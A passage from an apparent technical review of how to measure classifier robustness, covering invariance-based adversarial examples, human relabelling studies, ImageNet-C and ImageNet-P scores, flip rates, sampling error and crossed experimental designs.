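|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, then 9 | "6", then "9" | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 3, then 5 | "3", then "3" | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 6, then 9 | "6", then "4" | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an input whose true class has changed while the model's output has not. The paper contrasts this with the familiar kind of adversarial example, in which the output changes but the true class does not. Invariance-based examples occur when the model is too insensitive to relevant features, while the familiar kind occur when it is too sensitive to irrelevant ones.

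To find such inputs, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer holds one score for each class, plus many other numbers that don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's error rate was 29.5%, roughly on par with the widely used ResNet18 (30.4%) and ResNet50 (24.7%). A search procedure produced similar images for an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

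Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the training labels but not for using more features than that requires. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to make it fail. This pushes information about the class out of the ignored numbers.

Training for stability can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. This removes most small changes in brightness, so the classifier is very stable. But it can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to another that they read as a 4, and the classifier then has to give both the same answer.

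This can happen even when test accuracy is high. In another of their examples, the task is to tell which of two spheres with the same centre a point lies on, in a space of 500 dimensions. A classifier that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates scores nearly 100%. But an attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, which leaves the prediction the same.

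### How people relabelled the changed images

Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They used two limits on the size of a change. One was on the number of altered pixels, and the other, ε, was on how much the brightness of any pixel could change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For each test digit, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits and picked the closest match. It then altered the test digit to look more like that image. For the pixel-count version, it also tried to undo changes that were not needed to change the class, and successful images differed from the originals in about 26 pixels on average. The program made 100 images for each limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

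Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

The researchers then ran several classifiers on the images that people had given a new label. The table compares an undefended classifier with two designed for stability, ABS and Binary-ABS. All three matched people's labels on 99% of unaltered digits.

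| Limit on the change | Images with a new label, out of 100 | Undefended | ABS | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 55 | 80% | 58% | 47% |
| ε = 0.3 | 21 | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| ε = 0.4 | 37 | 51% | 18% | 8% |

The stable classifiers agreed with people less often in every row. When they disagreed, it was usually because they had kept the old answer.

Some of these figures are unreliable. The paper reports that 55 images in the pixel-count test met the 70% rule, 34 kept their old label and 18 produced no consensus, which adds up to 107. The 2019 version gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The 55 probably includes every image for which the most common answer was new, since the researchers used that looser rule to select images for the classifiers. The row for ε = 0.3 is based on only 21 images. The undefended classifier also did much worse in the 2019 version,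 with 54% in the pixel-count test and 0% at ε = 0.3, so its advantage depends on which version one uses. Better evidence comes from a series of classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues trained to resist changes of different sizes. The larger the change a classifier was trained to resist, the less often it matched people's labels on the relabelled images.

One classifier's developers had proved that it keeps the correct test label on at least 87% of test digits, whatever an attacker does within ε = 0.4. On all 100 of the program's images at that limit, its answers matched the old labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, 88% of which people gave a new label, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the old label, which is now wrong for many of these images.

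### Why a smaller limit does not solve the problem

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a limit small enough to prevent any allowed change from altering the class also excludes changes the classifier should handle. They show two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch, one with the bird replaced by a pineapple and the other with invisible noise added. By the usual measure of distance between images, both are equally far from the original. Any limit that excludes the pineapple therefore also excludes the noise, so the classifier may fail on the noise. Raising the limit to include the noise would require the classifier to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

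A better measure of distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With it, one could classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

They also explain why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so crude features predict the class unusually well. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably a poor one in handwriting generally. Training on rotated and shifted digits made such features less predictive, and classifiers then agreed with people's labels more often. Those trained to resist large changes still agreed less often than the undefended classifier.

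The measurements cover only MNIST, which the researchers chose because no other image task had classifiers that could resist such large changes. For photographs, they offer only examples and an argument. The problem is probably small when the allowed changes are too slight for people to notice.

### Counting only changes that preserve the label

One remedy is to exclude every transformed input whose true label has changed. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) count a failure only if the classifier is right on x, x and x' have the same true label, and the classifier is wrong on x'. Every such failure satisfies both h(x') ≠ c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x'), where h gives the classifier's answer and c the true label, and Diochnos and colleagues summarise the definition by these two inequalities. With two possible labels, both can hold only if c(x) = c(x'). With more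 labels, both can hold even when the true label changes. For example, they hold if a 6 becomes a 9 and the classifier answers "4", but Suggala and colleagues would not count this as a failure because the true label has changed.

Their adversarial risk is the average over inputs x of

max over allowed x' with c(x') = c(x) of { [h(x') ≠ c(x)] − [h(x) ≠ c(x)] },

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The subtraction removes errors that the classifier made before any change. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, if the attacker can choose between the original and the transformed version, the risk is 4%, because only 4 inputs went from right to wrong.

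Suggala and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier researchers had found a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The older definition penalises an accurate classifier, like the perfect one in the bit-string example, for changing its prediction when the true label changes. They prove that, under the new definition, any classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary error and adversarial risk is also as accurate as possible, so the conflict disappears. The older definition gives the same result if no two inputs within the allowed distance have different labels, but may not otherwise. The proof assumes that the reference labels are themselves the best possible and that the learner can choose any function, so it does not show that real training avoids the conflict.

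A practical drawback of the definition is that someone has to know c(x') to decide which transformed inputs count. It also excludes every case where the model keeps its answer even though the correct answer has changed. The measure would leave out all the digits to which people gave a new label, and so would miss the errors that Tramèr and colleagues found in the certified classifier.

### Specifying how the answer should change

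Another remedy is to keep such transformations in the test and state in advance how they should change the answer. A task is equivariant if transforming the input changes the correct output by a known rule. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, give the example of predicting trajectories from drone footage. When the drone rotates, the predicted trajectory should rotate too, so an unchanged prediction would be wrong.

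Their test undoes the transformation on the output before comparing. Let g be a transformation, such as a rotation, and g⁻¹ its reverse. Let x' be a slightly noisy copy of x. The prediction h(x) is robust if

distance between h(x) and g⁻¹(h(g(x'))) ≤ δ

for every allowed g and every x' within distance ε of x. If the only allowed g is to do nothing, this is ordinary prediction change with a tolerance of δ.

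Suppose a model estimates the direction of an arrow in a photograph, and answers 10° for an arrow that points at 0°. The tester then rotates the photograph by 90°. If the model now answers 100°, undoing the rotation gives 10° again, and the model passes, although both answers are wrong by 10°. If it still answers 10°, undoing the rotation gives −80°, which is 90° away from the first answer, and the model fails. Equivariance thus generalises relative robustness. Testing for it requires no true labels, and a model can still pass with consistently wrong predictions.

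Schuchardt and colleagues prove that if a model's design guarantees the right response to every transformation g, we only need to check its stability under noise. They applied this to a network that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms. These forces should rotate with the molecule. For tiny shifts of the atoms, the guaranteed limits on how far predictions could move were on average 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average error.

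The method requires knowing beforehand how the transformation changes the correct answer. Molecules follow an exact rule, but digits do not. A half-turn swaps 6 and 9, leaves 0 and 8 unchanged, and turns 4 into something that is not a digit. There is also no general rule for how a careless paraphrase changes the answer to a question. Schuchardt and colleagues add that models without built-in equivariance perform better on some tasks, and that a model designed to be equivariant can fail to be so in practice, for instance when software has to fill in pixels after rotating an image.

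### Checking that a transformation preserves the label

Most studies use neither remedy and instead try to show that label changes are rare. How rare they have to be depends on the size of the effect being measured. Suppose a model's flip rate under paraphrase is 8%, and 3% of the paraphrases changed the correct answer. If the model rightly changed its answer on all of those, only 5% of inputs show an unwarranted flip. If it wrongly kept its answer on all of them, it responded badly on 11% of inputs, the 8% where it flipped plus the 3% where it should have.

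Some transformations are supposed to preserve the label by construction. For example, a programmer can rename a variable without changing what the program does. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, applied 39 published transformations from four research projects to C and C++ functions and read up to 20 of the results for each transformation. They found that 23 of the 39 transformations changed what the code did. A rule can be correct in general and still fail in an unusual case. For instance, a simple program that rewrites "for" loops as "while" loops can produce a loop that never ends if the original contains a "continue" statement.

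Hort and colleagues warn that the 16 transformations they kept may have faults they did not find. A transformation that damages 10% of functions would pass a check of 20 randomly chosen functions about 12% of the time. But two models that detect vulnerable functions changed their predictions in 49% of cases under these transformations, too often for a few missed faults to explain. Checking that a transformation preserves a function's behaviour is also stricter than checking that it preserves the label, because a function can behave differently and still be vulnerable.

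For text, researchers usually ask people whether the correct answer has changed. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged 328 paraphrased instructions for AI agents before the agents were tested. They found that 319 (97.3%) kept the task the same, and that the remaining risk came from replaced words. Some replacements were correct but obscure, such as "cackleberry" for an egg. An agent may fail on that paraphrase because it doesn't know the word, and human approval of the paraphrase doesn't rule this out.

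Annotators also need to know what has to stay the same. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a question that asks which "two terms" describe weather. A paraphrase turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into a longer description, and both annotators objected that the question asked for terms. The importance of their objection depends on whether the paraphrase must keep the same meaning or the same correct answer.

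Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use the second standard in *Brittlebench*. They added typos to test questions, deleted common words, and split or merged words, then used a language model to judge whether the expected answer still held. The judge found 5 failures in 2,400 questions, or 0.2%. These involved phrases such as "greater than", where a small edit can change the logic of a question.

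Three human annotators checked a smaller sample. They agreed with one another on 89.2% of judgments and with the judge on 94%. If they too had found nearly every question intact, both figures would be close to 100%, so they probably saw more damage than the judge. The difference matters because typos lowered the accuracy of one tested model, Claude Opus 4.5, by 4.28 percentage points. Damaged questions could explain much of that loss if the damage rate were a few per cent, but almost none of it if the rate were 0.2%.

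Other studies rely on a judge model alone. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) used one to score 50 pairs of texts for each type of edit. The judge found no clear shift in intent among edits to the descriptions of a tool's parameters, although one edit replaced "standard deviation" with "variance measure". Variance is a different quantity, the square of the standard deviation. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), the judge accepted 98% of paraphrased reasoning in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. A model that changes its answer after reading a rejected paraphrase may be right to do so.

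The easiest check is a similarity score that software computes from the original and edited texts. Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 out of 1 for their edits, but the average can be high even if a few edits change the correct answer. The proof by Tramèr and colleagues also implies that a score that always separated edits that change the correct answer from edits that don't would be as hard to build as a perfect model for the task.

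Filtering can also distort the result. *Say It Another Way* (2025) keeps a paraphrase only if it passes three automatic filters, which the paper admits have shortcomings. If no paraphrase of a sentence passes, the original stays in the test set. A model run without random sampling gives the same answer to the same sentence, so every such case lowers the measured flip rate.

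## How are prediction change and label error measured?

To measure either kind of robustness, a tester chooses the transformations and their strengths, runs the model on every original input and its changed versions, counts the changed predictions and the wrong ones, and combines the counts into a score. The same predictions can give very different scores, depending on how the tester combines the counts.

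### Choosing the transformations

Many tests of image classifiers follow Hendrycks and Dietterich's design in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs. Each kind has five strengths, so the benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 altered copies of every photograph. They discouraged training on these corruptions and supplied four extra kinds to use during development.

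The strongest changes may destroy the information a classifier needs, so *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest strength in ImageNet-C, where the damage often hides the object. But how bad an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 133 combinations of change and strength. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a light "glass blur" lowered it by 8.1. Glass blur sometimes did more harm at low strength than at high strength. An average over strengths would hide this, so testers should also report each strength separately.

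Everything except the transformation should stay the same. Saxena and colleagues used the same questions and answer formats throughout, and fixed the random seed for each image so that its altered copies could be reproduced exactly. ImageNet-C isolates the transformation slightly less well. Its images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with added noise also has some compression damage.

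### Average and worst-case counts

Suppose a classifier labels five photographs and three altered copies of each.

| True label | Original | Blurred | Noisy | Darkened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Dog |
| Cat | Cat | Dog | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Dog | Cat | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Bird | Bird | Bird | Cat | Bird |

Of the 15 predictions on altered copies, 4 differ from the prediction on the original and 5 are wrong. A tester can turn these counts into rates in at least three ways.

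| Method | Flip rate | Label error |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all copies | 27% | 33% |
| Worst transformation for the whole set | 40% (noise) | 40% (blur or darkening) |
| Worst copy of each photograph | 80% | 80% |

Noise changes the most predictions but causes the fewest errors, because one of its two changes corrects a mistake.

Averaging over the copies is appropriate when the three changes occur at random and equally often. Counting only the worst copy of each photograph is appropriate when an attacker can choose the change for each photograph. With m copies per input, the worst-copy flip rate lies between the average flip rate and m times that average. The example reaches the upper limit because each flip falls on a different photograph. If the four flips had fallen on only two photographs, the worst-copy flip rate would be 40%.

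The "worst-case drop" in Saxena and colleagues is the largest loss of accuracy from any single setting applied to the whole test set. For Qwen3-VL-30B on MMBench, it was 29.4 percentage points, while the average loss over all 133 settings works out at about 1.7 points. An attacker who could choose a setting for each image separately would lower accuracy at least as much as the worst single setting does. The paper also uses "flip rate" only for answers that change from right to wrong, which excludes corrections and changes from one wrong answer to another.

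### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich score label error on ImageNet-C by comparing each model with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. For one kind of corruption, let E1 to E5 be a model's label errors at the five strengths, and B1 to B5 those of AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE = (E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5) / (B1 + B2 + B3 + B4 + B5).

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

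Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on brightness changes but 92.3% on impulse noise, which looks like scattered salt and pepper. One percentage point of error therefore adds about 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness, but only 1.1 for impulse noise. AlexNet is used by convention, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work. With an imaginary baseline that is always wrong, the mCE would be a plain average of error rates.

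A model can get a low mCE just by being accurate on undamaged images. To measure how much the damage adds, the researchers subtract the errors on clean images, E0 and B0:

relative CE = [(E1 − E0) + … + (E5 − E0)] / [(B1 − B0) + … + (B5 − B0)].

"Relative" here means relative to the clean error, so this score does not measure relative robustness in the sense of prediction change.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
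|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 58.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% | 43.2% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains on corrupted images came mostly from higher accuracy in general, and that robustness to corruption "in itself" had barely changed. However, ResNeXt-101, a larger network from the same period, improved on both measures.

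The conclusion also depends on how one measures the loss of accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, or 45 points. ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 71%, or 47 points, so its relative corruption error is 104%. But AlexNet started with only 56.5% accuracy and keeps a fifth of it, while ResNet-50 keeps almost two fifths of its 76.1%. ResNet-50 is therefore clearly more robust by the "relative robustness" of Schiappa and colleagues, which is the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps.

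### Flip probability

To measure prediction change, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which a small change accumulates, such as a shift of one pixel per frame. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

FP = (number of frames whose prediction differs from that of the frame before) / [m(n − 1)].

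Noise does not accumulate in this way, so each noisy frame is compared with the clean original instead.

The measured rate of prediction change depends on which frames are compared. Suppose that the prediction changes once in a 31-frame sequence, at frame 16. Comparing neighbouring frames measures how often the prediction changes from one frame to the next, which is 1 time in 30, or 3.3%. Comparing every later frame with the first measures how often the prediction differs from the original one, which is 16 times in 30, or 53%.

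The paper's "flip rate" is a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, whereas the flip rate defined earlier is a share of inputs. ResNet-50's mean flip rate of 58.0% means that its flip probability was on average 58% of AlexNet's, not that 58% of its predictions changed. Under brightness changes, for example, the prediction changed between neighbouring frames 4.89% of the time for AlexNet and about 3% of the time for ResNet-50.

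ResNet-18 has a lower mCE than VGG-19 on ImageNet-C but a higher mean flip rate on ImageNet-P. This is only weak evidence that label error and prediction change rank models differently, because the two benchmarks also use different input changes at different strengths.

### Newer benchmarks and current scores

ImageNet-C was designed for models trained on clean photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that it no longer tests models on unfamiliar damage, because the huge collections of web images used for training now include blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Their replacement uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Each distortion has five strengths, and the classifier chooses among 16 broad classes.

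EVA-G, the best model in the main results, had an average accuracy of 67.5% across all distortions and strengths. The best of 19 human participants scored 55.2%, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Although participants saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, the best participant beat every listed model on mosaics. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

Li and colleagues also checked that the distortions left enough information to identify the object by training one model on the same distortions, which raised its average accuracy from 57% to 88%. This check is useful for any test with strong changes, although the trained model may have relied on cues that people would not use.

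Researchers still use the older benchmarks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses CIFAR-10-C, a counterpart to ImageNet-C with smaller images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports ImageNet-C scores of 19.6 for the DINOv3 image model and 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2, where lower is better.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C. Saxena and colleagues also compute an mCE, but they divide by the errors of the model with the lowest clean accuracy in their study. Their best score on MMBench, 62.9%, is close to the 62.2% of ResNeXt-101, but the two scores are not comparable because they share only the formula.

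### One-pixel shifts

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured prediction change under a shift too small for people to notice. They resized photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped a 224 by 224 square from each, and then moved the square by one pixel. This removes a line of pixels from one edge and adds a new line at the opposite edge, as when a camera turns slightly. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose object stays visible in every possible square, so the shift should not change the true label.

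They report two measures. "Consistency" is the probability that the output stays the same under a random shift, and "adversarial robustness" is the share of photographs on which no allowed shift changes the output. They define the output either as the predicted label or as the photograph's nearest neighbour, which is whichever of about 1,300 other photographs of the same class has the most similar representation. The model's representation of a photograph is a list of numbers that other programs can use for tasks besides classification.

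The table gives the results for DINOv2.

| Output | Random, 1 pixel | Worst case, 1 pixel | Random, up to 9 pixels | Worst case, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.77% | 62.42% | 74.79% | 26.91% |

A one-pixel shift could change the nearest neighbour for almost 38% of photographs, but the predicted label for fewer than 7%. The nearest-neighbour test is much stricter because a tiny change in the representation can reverse the order of two photographs that are almost equally similar to the original. The test also has no counterpart in label error, because no neighbour is "correct".

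*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that six large image models were generally not robust to common edits such as compression and brightness changes. It also found that measures of the change in representation could predict the effect on later tasks, which is some reason to care about representations.

The result also depends on how the shift is defined. AFC, a network designed to resist shifts, is guaranteed to give the same output when pixels shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. When new pixels entered the image instead, its worst-case score on the nearest-neighbour test was 89.77%.

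Shifman and Weiss improved stability without retraining the model. They used a fixed rule to pick a smaller square from the image and gave the model only that square. A slightly shifted image usually contains the same square, so the model receives identical input. The method raised DINOv2's worst-case nearest-neighbour score from 62.42% to 95.14% but lowered its accuracy from 84.11% to 82.43%.

### Random and worst-case changes to a single prediction

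Average and worst-case measures can also disagree about which predictions are fragile. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler compared two scores for each prediction. The natural score is the probability that the prediction stays the same after a random input change of the kind expected in use. The adversarial score is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different prediction.

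The scores can differ because distance depends on only one direction. One prediction may be very close to a changed one, but only in a narrow direction that random errors seldom take. Another may be farther from any change but have changed predictions on several sides, so a random error is just as likely to alter it.

Scher and Trügler tested classifiers for iris flowers, radar signals and fog at Graz airport. For the flowers and radar signals, the two scores ranked the predictions in partly different orders, and how closely the orders matched depended on the assumed size of the random changes. The scores also differed for fog, where the likely errors in each weather input were derived from an ensemble of 10 estimates. Every fog prediction had at most a 50% chance of changing. The method needs a realistic model of input errors and becomes impractical for inputs with very many features, such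 as images.

### Sampling error

A flip rate measured on a test set is only an estimate of the rate on all similar inputs. If the inputs are independent, n is their number and F is the measured flip rate, the standard error is

√[F(1 − F)/n].

In the earlier example, 15 of 100 predictions changed, so the standard error is 3.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23% by Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula when the sample is small.

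For a change in label error, the calculation should use the pairing between original and changed inputs. With L and G again as the shares of losses (right to wrong) and gains (wrong to right), the standard error of the difference L − G is

√{[L + G − (L − G)²]/n}.

In the same example, L is 4% and G is 6%, which gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Treating the two sets of predictions as unrelated would give 5.5 points. The measured improvement of 2 points is smaller than both margins.

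Pairing can narrow or widen the interval. Classifiers A and B from the earlier comparison both went from 20% to 22% label error, but only 2 of A's predictions changed between right and wrong, compared with 42 of B's. The paired standard error is 1.4 points for A and 6.5 for B. Ignoring the pairing gives 5.8 for both, which makes B's interval too narrow. A less stable model therefore needs a larger test set to measure the same change in accuracy equally precisely.

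McNemar's test uses only the inputs whose predictions changed from right to wrong (losses) or from wrong to right (gains). If the transformation had no overall effect on accuracy, losses and gains would be equally likely. The example has 4 losses and 6 gains, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 75% of the time, so the test finds no evidence that accuracy changed. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, no such test is needed for stability, because a single flip proves that the transformation can change the model's predictions.

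Sampling error also affects worst-case scores, because the largest of many measured losses is partly due to chance. Saxena and colleagues used 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge. If 10% of answers changed between right and wrong with no real loss of accuracy, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and the largest loss in 133 independent measurements would average about 3.6 points. The reported worst-case losses on MMMU-Pro were between 5.6 and 14.5 points. Chance may therefore explain much of the smallest loss, but it cannot explain the losses of 26 to 34 points on MMBench.

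In some cases a milder change did more harm than a stronger one, which the researchers attribute to "true model behavior" because their changes are deterministic. But even with fixed seeds, the choice of questions introduces sampling error, and some of the cases they count rest on a single question.

### How many changed versions of each input?

The right number of versions depends on what the tester wants to know. For an average over a large dataset, Wang and colleagues found that one random version per input was often enough, because errors in the estimates for individual inputs cancel out. Adding inputs usually helps more than adding versions, since versions of the same input tend to flip together. If m is the number of versions per input and r is the correlation between their flips, the standard error becomes

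√{F(1 − F)[1 + (m − 1)r]/(nm)}.

Suppose the flip rate is 15% and flips have a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same input. Testing one changed version of each of 1,000 inputs gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Testing ten versions of each of 100 inputs also uses 1,000 changed inputs, but the standard error is 2.6 points. A tester who treated the ten versions as independent would wrongly report 1.1 points.

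A score for a single prediction needs many more versions. Scher and Trügler drew 10,000 for each flower and radar signal, and checked that this was enough by repeating the calculation 20 times. The results of every pair of runs correlated above 0.999. For worst-case scores, no number of random versions is clearly enough, because extra versions can only increase the number of failures found. Two worst-case flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of versions, chosen in the same way.

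### Flips caused by randomness alone

Some models, including most chatbots, choose their output partly at random. They can give different answers to an identical input, so some flips in a test would have happened without the transformation. A tester can estimate how many by running each original input twice under the same settings. The repeat run is useful even with random sampling switched off, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which occasionally changes an answer.

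Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Its answers change on 120 of them (12%) when the questions are paraphrased, and on 80 (8%) when the original wording is run a second time. Subtracting the 8% baseline leaves an excess of 4 percentage points. Treating the two rates as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 6.6 points for the excess.

The excess is not exactly the share of questions on which the paraphrase changed the model's usual answer, because a random flip can also cancel such a change. With two possible answers and the same baseline rate b on every question, that share is

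(F − b)/(1 − 2b),

or 4.8% here. The correction is small when the baseline is low. If the two rates were 34% and 30%, the difference would still be 4 points, but the share would be 10%. Neither calculation identifies which questions the paraphrase affected.

Subtraction fails if the transformation changes how random the answers are. Suppose a model answers "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time on the original wording, but always answers "A" on the paraphrase. Two runs on the original differ 48% of the time, while a run on the original differs from a run on the paraphrase only 40% of the time. Subtracting 48 from 40 gives −8 points, even though the paraphrase affected the model.

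The remedy is to run the changed input twice as well, and subtract the average of the two baselines. In this example they are 48% and 0%, so the result is 40 − 24 = 16 points. Let p(k) and p'(k) be the probabilities of answer k before and after the transformation. For one input, the expected result is

½{[p(1) − p'(1)]² + … + [p(K) − p'(K)]²}.

This is zero if the transformation leaves every probability unchanged, and positive otherwise. A measured value can still fall below zero through sampling error.

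The baseline must also use the same model version, sampling settings and number of runs as the test, or the subtraction is invalid. If a tester counts an input as unstable when any of ten paraphrases changes the answer, the baseline needs ten repeats of the original wording. If every question has two possible answers and an 8% chance of changing its answer on a single repeat, about 37% of questions would show at least one change in ten repeats. A worst-case flip rate of 40% would then be almost entirely due to randomness, but subtracting the single-repeat baseline of 8% would leave an apparent effect of 32 points.

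## Does a loss come from the transformation or from the model?

A model's score on transformed inputs depends on how much of the needed information the transformation destroys and on how sensitive the model is to that kind of change. These causes can interact, because a transformation may remove details that one model relies on and another ignores. Testing one model on one transformation cannot separate them. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on blurred photographs, the blur may have made many of them unrecognisable to anyone, or the classifier may handle blur badly.

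Flip rates are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a transformation turns every photograph black. Any deterministic classifier that was right on every original must change its answer on 90% of them, because it gives all the black images the same answer.

### A crossed design

Testing several models on several transformations, which is called a crossed design, gives more evidence. Suppose models A and B have the following accuracies.

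| Model | Originals | After T1 | After T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 70% |

Both models lose 10 percentage points under T1. Under T2, A loses 30 points and B loses only 10, so the effect of T2 depends on the model. Statisticians call this an interaction. It is 20 points for T2 and zero for T1, measured as the difference between the two models' losses.

B's result also limits how much of A's loss can come from destroyed information. B still classifies 70% of the inputs correctly after T2, so enough information survives to score at least 70%. A scored 60%, so at least 10 of the 30 points it lost were avoidable. The other 20 may have been avoidable too. If a third model scored 85% after T2, at least 25 of A's lost points would have been avoidable.

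Equal losses do not prove that the transformation destroyed information. Two models trained on the same photographs may share a weakness, in which case both could lose 10 points under T1 even if it destroyed none. Equal losses don't imply equal stability either. By the earlier inequality for label-preserving transformations, the flip rate under T1 can be from 10% to 30% for A and from 10% to 50% for B.

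### The choice of scale

T1 affects both models equally only if the loss is measured in percentage points. The odds of a correct answer are the accuracy divided by the error rate, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Measure of loss | A, T1 | B, T1 | A, T2 | B, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Share of original accuracy lost | 11% | 12.5% | 33% | 12.5% |
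| Fall in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1.79 | 0.54 |
| Error rate multiplied by | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Under T1, A looks more robust by the share of original accuracy lost, while B looks more robust by log-odds or by the growth in errors. The ranges through which their accuracies fell do not overlap, so a change of scale can make either loss larger. Under T2, A fell from 90% to 60% and B from 80% to 70%. B's range lies inside A's, so A loses more on any scale that gives higher values to higher accuracies.

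Psychologists have discussed this problem since 1978, when Geoff Loftus explained that a change of scale can remove an interaction unless the lines on its graph cross. The lines cross for T2, because A is ahead of B on the originals and behind it afterwards. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) warn that such interactions do not allow unambiguous conclusions about underlying mental processes. The same caution applies to conclusions about a model's sensitivity.

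The argument for log-odds is that the same damage may lower accuracy by fewer points when accuracy is close to 100%. T1 lowered B's odds from 4 to 2.33. Lowering A's odds by the same factor would have left A at 84%, so on this measure its actual 80% is a worse result than B's. But this reasoning holds only if damage multiplies the odds by a constant factor, which nobody has shown for classifiers in general.

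Percentage points are the right scale for a user who is harmed by each wrong answer, since 10 extra errors in 100 do the same harm whichever model makes them. A claim that one model is inherently more sensitive than another should come with a reason for the chosen scale or hold on several scales. *CodeCrash* (2025), a test of how well language models reason about computer programs, reports losses both in percentage points and as a percentage of the original score.

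### The same pictures with different pixel values

The effects of the transformation and the model are even harder to separate when developers retrain the model on transformed data, because both then change. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) found that the best classifiers of the time were almost equally accurate on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, but that MNIST was much easier to defend against attack. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that an attack program has altered, gave 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 attack was much weaker. It could change each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.03), compared with 0.3 on MNIST.

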